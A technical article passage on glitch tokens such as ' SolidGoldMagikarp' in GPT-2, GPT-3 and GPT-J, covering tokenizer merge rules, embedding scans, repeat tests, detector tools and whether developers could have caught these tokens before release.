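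*F* · log *R* · *L*

Suppose one pair occurs 10,000 times in a single repository and another occurs 1,000 times across 100 repositories, both in one language. Ordinary BPE merges the first pair. Under the new rule, the first pair scores zero, because log 1 = 0, and the second scores about 4,600. A much more lenient variant, which uses log (*R* + 1), gives the first pair about 6,900, so it still merges the pair from the single repository.

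The program can also skip any pair found in too few repositories or languages. This doesn't rule out any widely used token, because a longer token can never be in more repositories than its parts. But in tests on a single programming language, requiring at least 30 repositories left too few merges to fill a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens.

Chizhov and colleagues trained tokenizers on 36,052 files in 18 programming languages, then trained a 100-million-parameter model with each tokenizer on 15.7 billion tokens. They ran Land and Bartolo's repeat test on the 646 most suspicious tokens of each model and measured how many tokens appeared at least once in code from newer repositories.

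| Rule for merging | Failed the repeat test (of 646) | Tokens used in new code (of 32,768) | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* (ordinary BPE) | 640 | 29,240 | 3.623 |
| *F*, skipping pairs in fewer than 4 languages | 52 | 31,416 | 3.623 |
| *F* · log (*R* + 1) | 202 | 30,876 | 3.641 |
| *F* · log *R* | 72 | 31,066 | 3.643 |
| *F* · log *R* · *L* | 44 | 31,567 | 3.642 |

The true reduction may be larger than from 640 to 44, because almost every token tested in the ordinary vocabulary failed and there were probably more failing tokens beyond the 646 tested. Compression improved slightly, with each token covering a little more text than before. Most of the remaining failures are leftovers of common words, such as "OOLEAN" from "BOOLEAN", which the method is not designed to remove.

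The baseline is unusually bad, though, with 99% of the tested tokens failing, compared with typically 5–50% in Land and Bartolo's survey. This may be partly because the tokenizer's sample was small enough for a single project to dominate it easily. Some junk tokens, including "PHPFHIR" from one PHP project, appeared within the first 5,000 merges. A developer with a larger and more varied sample would probably see a smaller improvement.

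Chizhov and colleagues tested only code, where a repository is an obvious unit to count as a source. For ordinary text, they suggest using documents or books. The choice of unit could have decided the outcome for GPT-2. If the tokenizer's text included the r/counting threads and each page counted as a source, a prolific counter's name would have appeared in many sources and might have kept its token. If each website counted as a source, any name found only on Reddit would have scored zero, because log *R* is zero when there is only one source.

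## Scans of the embedding matrix

The text that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on shaped the model's embeddings, so anyone with the weights can look for under-trained tokens without the text. An embedding scan computes one number for each token, called the indicator, and sorts the vocabulary by it.

Scanning the embedding matrix takes very little computing. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the matrix has 50,257 rows, one per token, of 1,600 numbers each, or about 80 million numbers in total. Comparing every row with one reference vector takes less arithmetic than the model needs to process a single token of text. Choosing the indicator is the hard part, because one that ranks glitch tokens at the top in one model can rank them at the bottom in another.

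### Distance from the average vector

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the odd strings they kept seeing had vectors close to the centroid, the average of all the vectors in the vocabulary. This idea worked extremely well in GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the fifth-closest of the 50,257 tokens. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* reports that their earlier idea, that the strings had the shortest vectors, was wrong.

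Of the 50 tokens nearest to GPT-J's centroid, 37 are on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of "truly weird" tokens. The other 13 (token IDs 124, 125 and 177 to 187) represent the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 text. None of the 50 is therefore a false alarm, if a token that cannot occur in valid text counts as a correct flag.

The list of weird tokens comes mostly from a separate test. Rumbelow and Watkins put every token in the vocabulary into a repeat prompt for davinci-instruct-beta and discarded the ones it could repeat. They gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374, and picked the weird tokens from those. So distances measured in GPT-J predicted failures in GPT-3 models, which share its vocabulary but not its weights. Some of this agreement comes from how they searched, though, because they started with strings near the centre and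 gave those the most attention.

The same indicator behaves quite differently in GPT-2. Rumbelow and Watkins published the nearest and farthest tokens for three models:

| Model | Mean distance from centroid | Examples of the nearest tokens | Examples of the farthest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.391 | " externalToEVA" (1.531), " TheNitrome" (1.536) | "SPONSORED" (5.569), "soDeliveryDate" (5.413) |
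| GPT-2 XL | 1.838 | "'re" (1.099), " It" (1.106) | "rawdownload" (3.340), " TheNitrome" (3.324) |
| GPT-J | 1.003 | " attRot" (0.062), " SolidGoldMagikarp" (0.063) | "gif" (1.226), "kids" (1.203) |

The order is reversed in GPT-2 XL. Its 20 farthest tokens are five known glitch tokens, 13 control characters such as the tab, and two of the impossible bytes, while its nearest are some of the most common tokens in English. " TheNitrome" is near opposite ends of the list in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. A developer who had learned the method on GPT-J and sorted GPT-2 XL's vocabulary the same way would have found well-trained tokens instead of glitch tokens.

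In GPT-2 small, glitch tokens are among both the nearest and the farthest tokens. The 21 nearest are three known glitch tokens, 12 control characters and six impossible bytes, all at almost the same distance (1.531 to 1.537). The 20 farthest include four more glitch tokens: "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "isSpecialOrderable" and "natureconservancy". The 20 also include word endings such as "theless", "lihood" and "terday", which the model has certainly learned. Each of these endings nearly always follows one particular beginning, so the model can predict it with great confidence in that context and almost never elsewhere. The field names of an online shop may be there for the same reason, since they tend to appear in a fixed order in a page's code. If so, GPT-2 saw them in training.

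The claim that glitch tokens lie near the centroid of the token embeddings is false for GPT-2 XL and only partly true for GPT-2 small, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it for GPT-3. It has still become the standard summary. *AnomaLLMy* (2024), a paper on finding such tokens automatically, repeats it for both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

A correct ranking can look wrong because some unused tokens look identical to common ones when printed. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* listed the 1,000 tokens nearest to the centroid in Meta's LLaMA, and the list starts with brackets, digits and single letters. These are probably unused duplicates, though they look like false alarms because the characters are so common in text. Land and Bartolo point out that the Llama 2 tokenizer has a token for every possible byte as well as ordinary tokens for the common characters, so it never uses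 many of the byte tokens.

### Why these tokens were close to everything

The GPT-J distances make more sense once each vector is split into two parts: the centroid, which all tokens share, and the difference from the centroid, which is the token's own. *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), a LessWrong post about GPT-J's embeddings, reports that the centroid lies 1.718 from the origin and that the tokens' vectors are about 2 long on average, with hardly any variation. An ordinary token's own part is about 1.003 long. If it is at right angles to the shared part, the whole vector has a length of

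√(1.718² + 1.003²) ≈ 1.99

which matches the measured average. The own part of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 long, so its whole vector can be at most 1.718 + 0.063 = 1.781 long.

Rumbelow and Watkins's rejected guess was therefore nearly right for GPT-J. The vector of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only a little over a tenth shorter than average, but its distance from the centroid is a sixteenth of the average. Commenters on *Mapping the semantic void* explained why even a small difference in length is informative. When a vector has thousands of random coordinates, the large and small ones average out, so almost all such vectors have nearly the same length and lie at nearly the same distance from any given fixed point. A token far outside these narrow ranges is very unlikely to be there by chance.

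These tokens also have nearly identical embeddings in GPT-J. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " attRot" both lie about 0.06 from the centroid, so they are at most 0.13 from each other. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that tokens absent from training keep their random starting vectors, because those vectors would be scattered around the origin rather than bunched together 1.7 away from it. Something must have added the same large vector to every token's embedding, including those of tokens that never occurred in training. A constant in the embedding layer would have this effect, and each token's small offset from the centroid could then be what remains of its random starting vector.

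Tokens near the centroid are close to almost everything else, which is why they kept appearing in Rumbelow and Watkins's clusters. If the centre of a cluster of related words lies 0.5 from GPT-J's centroid, a glitch token 0.06 from the centroid is about √(0.5² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.50 from that centre. The words in the cluster lie about 1 from the centroid, so their typical distance from their own centre is √(1² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87, which is farther than the glitch token. The same holds for any cluster centre less than about 0.7 from the centroid, so a few tokens can be the nearest to many centres, even though k-means assigns each token to only one.

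Two commenters recognised this as hubness, a known effect in which a few items become the nearest neighbours of a large share of a dataset as the number of dimensions grows. One of them recalled a study of music search in which Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter" kept coming up for no obvious reason, and concluded that the tokens were probably nothing new. Hubness explains why anything near the centroid will look like a neighbour of everything, but not why these particular strings were there, which depends on training, or why GPT-3 could not repeat them. Hubness also suggests that the discovery was partly luck, because the glitch tokens in GPT-2 XL are unusually far from the centroid and the same search would probably have missed them.

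### Measuring from tokens known to be unused

Glitch tokens bunch together in all three models, and only the position of the bunch varies. A scan can allow for this by measuring each token's distance from other tokens that the model cannot have seen in training. This is the method that Land and Bartolo use for models with tied embeddings. They pick *n* tokens that are known to be unused, with output embeddings *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and take their average as a reference vector:

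*r* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

The indicator for a token *t* is the cosine distance between its output embedding *u*ₜ and the reference,

*d*(*t*) = 1 − (*u*ₜ · *r*) / (‖*u*ₜ‖ ‖*r*‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. With *r* = (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) has a distance of 0 although it is twice as long, and a token at (4, −3) has a distance of 1 although it is exactly as long as *r*. The lower the value, the more suspect the token.

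For output embeddings, direction is a safer guide than length because training can lower a token's score in more than one way. In a comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Nanda plotted output embeddings against each token's frequency in OpenWebText. Some of the rarest tokens had very short vectors and a strongly negative constant in their score, while others had long vectors and a less negative constant. Both combinations keep the model from predicting the token, so a scan for short output vectors would miss the tokens with long ones.

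The reference tokens can be spare tokens, which many vocabularies include, or the extra rows at the end of many matrices that only pad them to a convenient size. GPT-2 has neither, but the tokens for the 13 impossible byte values can serve instead. Someone has to choose the references by hand, and Land and Bartolo name this as the main obstacle to automating the scan for tied models. A supposedly unused token that the model did see in training would skew the reference.

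For models with untied input and output embeddings, *Fishing for Magikarp* uses a simpler indicator, the length ‖*e*ₜ‖ of the token's input embedding *e*ₜ. The shorter the vector, the more suspect the token. This indicator needs no reference tokens. It also avoids flagging a marker that opens a text, which the model reads constantly but never has to write, so its output embedding looks like that of a token that never occurred in training.

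A complication with output embeddings is that training can add the same vector *c* to all of them without changing a single prediction. The score of every token rises by the same amount, *c* · *h*, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If *c* is large, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction and the cosine distances become hard to distinguish. Land and Bartolo noticed very similar vectors in Google's Gemma models, and tried subtracting the average vector from every embedding before computing the cosine distance. They also tried the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the reference. The table gives the number of tokens that each version found and a repeat test then confirmed:

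| Model | Cosine distance | Cosine distance after subtracting the average | Straight-line distance | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | Not applicable |
| OLMo v1.7 | 177 | 178 | 179 | 175 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 60 | 53 |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 3,052 | Not applicable |

No version is consistently better, so Land and Bartolo kept the simplest. For GPT-2 Medium the choice makes no difference to the count.

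### When short vectors are a reliable sign

The input length works only if training leaves absent tokens with shorter vectors than the rest. Developers usually start by drawing each of a vector's *d* coordinates at random around zero. If the standard deviation is σ, the vector's length comes to about

σ √*d*

With 4,096 coordinates and σ = 0.02, the starting length is 0.02 × 64 = 1.28, and it varies by only about 1% from token to token. If a token never occurs in the training text, its vector keeps that length unless weight decay shrinks it, while the vectors of tokens that do occur change length. Whether the absent tokens' vectors end up among the shortest depends on how they were treated and on how long the trained vectors become. Three models that Land and Bartolo examined show the possible outcomes.

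Untrained tokens are easiest to find in OLMo v1.7, because weight decay shrank their vectors almost to zero and nearly every trained token has a longer vector. In GPT-NeoX, weight decay does not affect tokens absent from the training data, but their vectors are still short compared with the others, so vector length is still a good predictor of which tokens are untrained.

For the first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay, Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. Absent tokens keep their starting vectors in both GPT-NeoX and OLMo v1, so the results probably differed because OLMo's starting vectors were not clearly shorter than its trained ones. If the trained vectors in the example above also had lengths of around 1.28, the absent tokens would rank in the middle and nobody would check them.

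An outsider may have trouble predicting which case applies because developers often don't document how they used weight decay, but a company scanning its own model would know. It could also plot the embedding lengths first. In most of the surveyed models, this plot has a small, separate peak near zero, made up of the tokens the scan is meant to find.

### Testing the top 2%

The indicator ranks the tokens but doesn't set a cutoff. Land and Bartolo run their repeat test on the 2% of tokens that rank as most suspect, leaving out unreachable and partial UTF-8 tokens. The test uses three prompts. The first shows 19 completed copies of the token, the second imitates an assistant that repeats any phrase it is asked to explain, and the third repeats the token several times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the 1% threshold applies to the highest probability the model gives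 the right token at any of these positions.

To find out how much they missed by stopping at 2%, they ran the test on almost the entire vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, flagging tokens by input length:

| OLMo v1.7 tokens | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most suspect 2% | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All the others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |

Of the 993 flagged tokens, 175 failed the test, a precision of about 18%. They made up 92% of all the tokens that failed (the recall). Picking 993 tokens at random would have found about four, so the scan found 46 times as many. The survey's main table lists 178 instead, which is the count for the cosine distance after subtracting the average.

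The scan's precision of 18% is close to the maximum possible. Only 191 tokens in the whole vocabulary fail, so even a perfect ranking would give 191 out of 993, or 19%. Land and Bartolo report no false alarms among the tokens with the very lowest indicator values, so the top of the ranking consists almost entirely of real failures. Recall is more impressive, since only about one in 3,000 of the tokens the scan passed over was a confirmed failure.

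OLMo's indicators closely match its actual token counts, from tokens that never occur to the most common ones. This matters for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because outsiders don't have the training text, so the weights are their best evidence of how often a token appeared in it.

The 2% limit suits OLMo better than it suits some other models. Gemma 2B failed on 3,161 of the 5,117 tokens tested, so there must be many more failures further down its list. In GPT-2, by contrast, at most 7% of the tested tokens failed.

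### " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2 and its successors

Land and Bartolo scanned four models that use the GPT-2 vocabulary. Their results bear most directly on whether a scan would have caught the famous token:

| Model | Embeddings | Tested | Confirmed | " SolidGoldMagikarp" confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Tied | 999 | 49 | No |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 999 | 67 | No |
| Phi-2 | Untied | 999 | 103 | Yes |
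| GPT-J | Untied | 999 | 200 | Yes |

The full procedure would have caught SolidGoldMagikarp in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The choice of indicator probably doesn't explain this difference. The procedure ranked tokens by cosine distance in models with tied embeddings and by the length of the input embedding vector in untied models, but in OLMo, where both indicators are available, their results differ by only two tokens.

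In GPT-2, " SolidGoldMagikarp" could have escaped detection either because it ranked outside the most suspect 2%, or because the scan flagged it and it then passed the repeat test. Land and Bartolo don't say which happened, but the second is more likely. The token never occurs in OpenWebText, and if it was also absent from GPT-2's own training text, its vector should point in much the same direction as those of the impossible bytes.

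Land and Bartolo's test would also have been easy to pass. Their first prompt shows the same token dozens of times, and the model only has to give that token a probability of 1%. GPT-2 XL could copy half of the anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins tried after seeing just three examples with other strings. GPT-2's tied embeddings should also help, because the same vector represents a token in the input and scores it as the next output. GPT-J has separate vectors for these, and training has done almost nothing to the input vector beyond leaving it near the centroid.

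If this is right, a developer scanning GPT-2 would have found " SolidGoldMagikarp" on a list of about 1,000 suspects, tested it and removed it. Related tokens would have stayed on the list. The tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed in GPT-2 include the usernames " TheNitrome" and " RandomRedditor", as well as "InstoreAndOnline" and " externalToEVA". Investigating the usernames would probably have led the developer to r/counting and from there to the other names, but the scan itself gives no reason to investigate them.

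### What can be inferred about GPT-3

The strangest behaviour came from GPT-3, whose embeddings OpenAI has not released. It is also uncertain which indicator would be appropriate for GPT-3. Nanda wrote in 2023 that he believed GPT-3 has untied embeddings, and warned that clustering results from GPT-2 would therefore not carry over to it. If he was right, GPT-J is a better guide than GPT-2, and a scan of GPT-J ranks " SolidGoldMagikarp" almost at the top.

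*Mapping the semantic void* offers some indirect evidence. It replaced token vectors in GPT-J with artificial ones at chosen distances from the centroid, and asked the model to complete the sentence "A typical definition of … is". For a vector exactly at the centroid, the answer was "a person who is not a member of a group", and nearby vectors gave variations on it. Known glitch tokens in the same prompt drew very similar answers from GPT-3. It defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture", and several others as people who did not belong to some group or religion. The paper concludes that some of these tokens probably also lie at unusual distances from the centroid in GPT-3.

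A later test reported in the comments weakens this argument. When the author left the space between the quotation marks empty, the answer was "A person who is a member of a group." Such models may just produce this phrase when the prompt gives them nothing to define. The GPT-3 answers would then show that a glitch token carries almost no information, which fits a vector near the centroid and other positions equally well.

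A more practical approach is to scan an open model that has the same vocabulary and try its suspect tokens on the closed one. Rumbelow and Watkins in effect did this with GPT-J and GPT-3. Land and Bartolo did it deliberately for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using open models built on the same tokenizer. They disguised the suspect strings as passwords in Python code and asked the models to copy each one exactly onto its own line. Every OpenAI model they tried that was older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings, including " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative". Some models then could not distinguish the original string from their own wrong copy.

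Scanning a substitute model works because models with the same vocabulary share its leftover tokens. But the results can be wrong for a particular token, as with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2 and GPT-J. OpenAI would not have needed a substitute, since it had GPT-3's weights and could have computed all of these indicators directly.

### Other detectors

Another scan of GPT-J appeared within two weeks of the original discovery. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, starts from a piece of geometry. Suppose a token's output embedding *u*₀ is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings,

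*u*₀ = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. For any internal state *h*, the token's score *u*₀ · *h* is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so some other token always scores at least as high. A model that always picks the highest score could practically never write the token, whatever the prompt.

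The author's laptop could not check this exactly in 4,096 dimensions, so the post draws 3 million random directions and records which token scores highest in each. With 50,257 random vectors in place of the real embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times. With GPT-J's embeddings, 510 tokens never did, including 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones. As a scan for the tokens on that list, the method has a precision of 17% and a recall of 64%. Many of the false alarms are letters, digits and punctuation marks, which make up 72 of the 510.

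The experiment is less convincing as an explanation. The argument applies only to output embeddings, and the post most likely used GPT-J's input embeddings. The tokens that ranked first most often include "gif" and "kids", which Rumbelow and Watkins also found farthest from the centroid. GPT-J's input and output embeddings are untied, so a token's position among the input vectors does not limit what the model can write. The argument would apply to GPT-2, whose embeddings are tied, but GPT-2 XL's glitch tokens are on the outside of the cloud.

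Later detectors rely more on running the model. GlitchHunter, from a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, groups tokens with similar embeddings and tests samples from each group. GlitchProber tests a sample of the vocabulary, records the model's internal activity and trains a classifier to screen the remaining tokens. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about its next output. All three need access to the weights, and their papers claim improvements over earlier methods. *AnomaLLMy* instead applies an automated search to GPT-4, where only the model's responses are available.

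The claims for these detectors are hard to compare with Land and Bartolo's 92% recall because the detectors look for a different set of tokens. They generally define a glitch by behaviour, so a well-trained token that a model misspells counts as a correct detection for them but a false alarm for a scan of the embeddings. Running the model should find more failures of that kind. It would add little for a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, which already ranks fifth when the vocabulary is sorted by distance from the centroid.

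## Why a flagged token is not yet a known failure

Adam Scherlis wrote about odd tokens in GPT-2's embeddings in December 2021, about 13 months before Rumbelow and Watkins. He was working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and had looked at the weights of GPT-2 small. He found a tight cluster of strange tokens and proposed much the same explanation that later became standard. He also tried two odd strings on GPT-3, but he did not discover that it malfunctions on such strings because he never asked it to repeat one.

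### The clump of December 2021

Scherlis wanted to see how much he could learn from the embedding matrix and a few related parameters alone. One of the 768 numbers in each token's vector, number 138, seemed to track how common the token was. It was higher for tokens that BPE had created early, which are usually the frequent ones, and for tokens with short vectors. The tokens in the clump broke this pattern because they had short vectors, all of almost the same length, but low values of number 138.

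This is probably the same group that Rumbelow and Watkins later found nearest to GPT-2 small's centroid.

Scherlis first noticed the outliers in an experiment that removed all of GPT-2's layers and left only the embeddings. Because GPT-2's embeddings are tied, this stripped-down model scores each possible output *v* for an input *u* by the product of their vectors, *u* · *v*. If all vectors had the same length, every token would score highest with itself, and the model would return whatever it received. It returns a different token when

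‖*v*‖ cos θ > ‖*u*‖

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose *u* has length 3, *v* has length 4 and cos θ is 0.9. Then *u* · *v* is 3 × 4 × 0.9 = 10.8, while *u* · *u* is only 9, so the input *u* produces the output *v*.

Almost all tokens came back unchanged. Some came back without their leading space because, Scherlis explained, the two versions of a word have similar vectors and the one with the space is usually shorter. Other exceptions puzzled him. In many of them, the longer of the two vectors belonged to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", and many of the shorter vectors were in the clump.

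This in effect tested whether GPT-2 could repeat tokens without its layers, and it failed on the odd ones. But OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to work that way, so the result gave no reason to expect the complete model to make the same mistakes.

Scherlis guessed that the clump contained tokens that were useless to GPT-2. They might have been common in the tokenizer's training text but not in the model's. Some of the odd tokens came from the game Puzzle & Dragons, the website of the Nature Conservancy (a charity) and the online shop of David's Bridal, which suggested to him that the tokenizer's text contained too many pages from a few sources.

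His notes stayed unpublished for a year. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists them as *An exploration of GPT-2's embedding weights*, posted on 13 December 2022, 54 days before Rumbelow and Watkins announced their discovery. The case therefore shows that someone could find these tokens in the weights by 2021, but not that other researchers had long ignored a public warning. The notes received 44 points and four comments in that listing, compared with 679 points for the 2023 announcement. Readers were probably more interested in a model that insulted people than in a cluster on a scatterplot.

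### Continuing a text and copying a string

Scherlis tested his guess on a model. He gave "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" to davinci, the original version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. The model produced the kind of data found in the source code of David's Bridal product pages, such as product numbers and colour options. Given "natureconservancy", it produced a working web address for an image. The address contains an eight-digit number that the model is very unlikely to have produced by chance, so the address was almost certainly in GPT-3's training data.

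He took these results as partial evidence against his guess, because GPT-3 clearly made some use of the tokens. But he thought his guess could still be right if GPT-3 was large enough to learn obscure tokens that GPT-2 did not learn.

The evidence against his guess was weaker than it looked. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on much more text than GPT-2, so what GPT-3 learned about a string is weak evidence of whether GPT-2's training data included it. The two strings were also a poor choice for testing an explanation of the clump, because their vectors are among the longest in GPT-2 small, while the tokens in the clump have short ones.

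More importantly, the prompts could not show whether GPT-3 handled the tokens correctly, because a model can learn to process a token as input without learning to output it. To continue a text, a model only needs to associate the token with the kind of text it comes from. An association with code from a shop's website, for example, is enough to produce a plausible product page. To repeat the token, the model has to identify it exactly and then score it above the other 50,256 tokens.

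Experiments in 2023 suggested that a model may fail to repeat a token even when it associates the token with sensible words. In the comments on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post, a reader reported asking text-davinci-003 for words associated with each known glitch token. For "gmaxwell", the username of someone involved with Bitcoin, it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin". Watkins added that the models connected "SpaceEngineers" with space and engineering. Yet when he and Rumbelow asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat "SpaceEngineers", one answer was "slaught". The comparison is not exact, because the two results may come from different versions of GPT-3.

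Even the associations listed for " SolidGoldMagikarp" were wrong. The first were "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate", which are all close in meaning to "distribute", the word the models usually substituted for the token.

The string Scherlis had tried, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", also failed when someone asked a model to repeat it. Rumbelow and Watkins list "buyable newcom" and the remark that "Buyable" is a word among davinci-instruct-beta's answers to requests to repeat the longer glitch tokens. Both answers presumably came from that string. OpenAI already offered davinci-instruct-beta in 2021, so Scherlis could have seen something similar by changing one prompt.

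### Why a base model hides the fault

A base model only continues text, so if a user types a strange string and the model writes a strange page, the page may be a good continuation. Failures are easier to recognize in an instruction-following model because it receives requests that have right answers. If it is asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and replies "distribute", anyone can see that the reply is wrong.

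A base model's failure to repeat a token is almost no evidence about the token, because base models often ignore instructions. When Rumbelow and Watkins gave GPT-2 and GPT-J their "please repeat" prompts, the models almost never repeated the glitch tokens. GPT-2 XL occasionally declared itself a god, and one completion read "I'm not sure if you're a human or a pokemon."

A better test uses a prompt whose natural continuation is a copy of the flagged token, as Rumbelow and Watkins did with their three-shot prompt. Its three copied examples ("Turntable", " expectation" and "215") include capital and small letters, digits, and strings with and without a leading space, which together indicate that the string should be copied exactly.

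In that test, the results for ordinary words matter as much as those for the glitch tokens. GPT-2 small failed on 79% of the anomalous tokens but also on 18% of the words. Suppose a developer had run this test on its whole vocabulary, and that the 133 "truly weird" tokens failed at the first rate and all others at the second:

133 × 0.79 ≈ 105 weird tokens failing

50,124 × 0.18 ≈ 9,022 other tokens failing

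Only about one failure in 87 would then be a token the developer was looking for. GPT-J copied all 100 sample words, so its list would contain far fewer ordinary tokens. But a sample of that size cannot rule out a failure rate of 2%, which would add about 1,000 ordinary tokens to the list. A repeat test on a base model is therefore most useful after an embedding scan has narrowed the candidates, which is how Land and Bartolo used theirs.

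Users of base models may have seen the fault without recognising it. One commenter on the 2023 discovery recalled seeing odd completions connected with "TPPStreamerBot", another glitch token, on an earlier public text generator. He said this after the news broke, so it is weak evidence, but it is plausible because such generators produced nonsense all the time and users couldn't tell when a single token was responsible. When davinci-instruct-beta was prompted to repeat the same string, it gave it as "TPP voluntee", an error that is much harder to overlook.

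People can also mistakenly blame a token for output that has another cause. One reader gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked what the language's inventor might say about itself. GPT-3 described a powerful being able to distribute its code across the universe. Another commenter suggested replacing the glitch tokens with random strings or ordinary tokens. The first reader then ran the prompt with no tokens, and GPT-3 still described a sentient being working towards its goals, so the theme had come from the wording of the prompt.

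### What a complete repeat test would have cost

Testing every token in the vocabulary, flagged or not, was cheap. For its largest GPT-3 models, OpenAI charged outside users $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and answer until September 2022 and $0.02 after that.

Rumbelow and Watkins's repeat requests are about 11 to 13 tokens long, including the token under test. If the answer may take up the rest of a budget of 30 tokens, the whole vocabulary needs

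50,257 × 30 = 1,507,710 tokens

At the earlier price, this costs about $90 (1,507.71 × $0.06). The three-shot prompt is longer, at about 30 tokens, so with ten more for the answer the budget would be 40 tokens.

| Test | Requests | Tokens charged | Cost at $0.06 per 1,000 | Cost at $0.02 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one repeat request | 1 | 30 | $0.0018 | $0.0006 |
| Whole vocabulary, one repeat request each | 50,257 | 1.5 million | $90 | $30 |
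| Whole vocabulary, three-shot prompt | 50,257 | 2.0 million | $121 | $40 |
| Whole vocabulary, all twelve repeat requests | 603,084 | 18.1 million | $1,086 | $362 |

These are upper estimates for the answers, since a correct copy takes only a few tokens. The budgets could be off by a factor of two without changing the conclusion. The one request that would have exposed "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" in 2021 cost less than a fifth of a cent. OpenAI would have paid only for the computing, and anyone could run the three-shot test on GPT-2 at home.

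A program can compare each answer with the original string, but someone still has to read the failures. The 2023 sweep of the vocabulary with davinci-instruct-beta left a few thousand tokens to read. Reading 3,000 failures at ten seconds each would take a little over eight hours and probably cost more than the $90 for the test.

### Deciding that a failure matters

A scan flags a token based on where its embedding lies in the weights or how often the token appears in a text. Asking the model to repeat the token shows what the model does with it. Neither result shows whether the behaviour matters, so a developer with a list of 3,000 failures would have to judge that for each kind of token on the list.

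How surprising a failure seems depends on what people expect of the model. GPT-2 small fails to copy almost a fifth of ordinary words, so its failure to copy a field name from a bridal shop would hardly stand out. The same failure is far more surprising in a model that follows instructions and repeats nearly everything else correctly. Even if Scherlis had run a repeat test on GPT-2, he might reasonably have attributed a failure to the model being weak.

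The kind of failure also matters. If a model answered "sovereignty" when asked to repeat "ignty" and "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", an automatic comparison would mark both answers as equally wrong, but only the second has no visible connection to the request.

For a company selling access to the model, it matters most whether customers would encounter the fault. A reviewer could have dismissed "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" because hardly anyone types it. " TheNitrome" would have been harder to dismiss, because an ordinary question about a real game studio produced an answer about curry. But a reviewer would have learned this only by putting the token into a question a user might ask, and neither an embedding scan nor a repeat test does that.

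## What a scan could have changed before each release

The claim that a scan would have caught the glitch tokens before release depends on five premises:

1. The data for the scan existed before the release.
2. The developer could run the scan cheaply.
3. The glitch tokens would have stood out in the results.
4. Someone would have recognised their behaviour as a failure.
5. The developer could still have done something about it.

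All five must hold for the same release. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). The argument also depends on someone deciding to run a scan, and there is no public sign that OpenAI did.

### How well the premises hold in general

A developer can scan the vocabulary and the training text before training begins, but can scan the final embeddings only after training ends. By then, the most thorough repair, a new vocabulary, requires training the model again. This is less of a problem if the developer also trains smaller models. Land and Bartolo recommend checking for under-trained tokens after small test runs. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 and GPT-3 in several sizes, so if it trained the smaller models first, it could have scanned them before training the largest.

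The data can also exist before anyone knows what to look for. The cosine-distance scan works because training pushes the output embeddings of tokens absent from the training data in a shared direction. For this, Land and Bartolo cite a 2021 paper by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, which came out after both GPT-2 and GPT-3. But nobody needs that theory to count tokens, and Adam Scherlis found the clump in GPT-2 small in 2021 by exploring the weights.

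The least doubtful premise is that developers could have afforded a scan. *AnomaLLMy* reports a search of GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens through the public API for $24.39. A developer's main expense would be the staff time spent choosing an indicator and reading the results.

The third premise holds for glitch tokens as a group, though not for every token or every indicator. The main worry is hindsight. Rumbelow and Watkins could tell which end of a ranking was suspicious because they already knew some of the strange tokens, and a developer in 2019 would not have known any. The developer could instead have used the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 as examples, or looked for tokens that never appeared in the training text, which requires no examples.

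The fourth premise is the weakest, because a failure is easy to recognise only in a model that usually succeeds. How well the premise holds and which repairs are possible both depend on the release.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had the tokenizer, the training text and the weights for all four releases, so it could have run every kind of scan before each one. Outsiders had access to much less of this material.

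| Release | What outsiders could scan beforehand | How visible the failure was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Nothing at first, then the sizes already released | Faint in the smallest model, clearer in GPT-2 XL |
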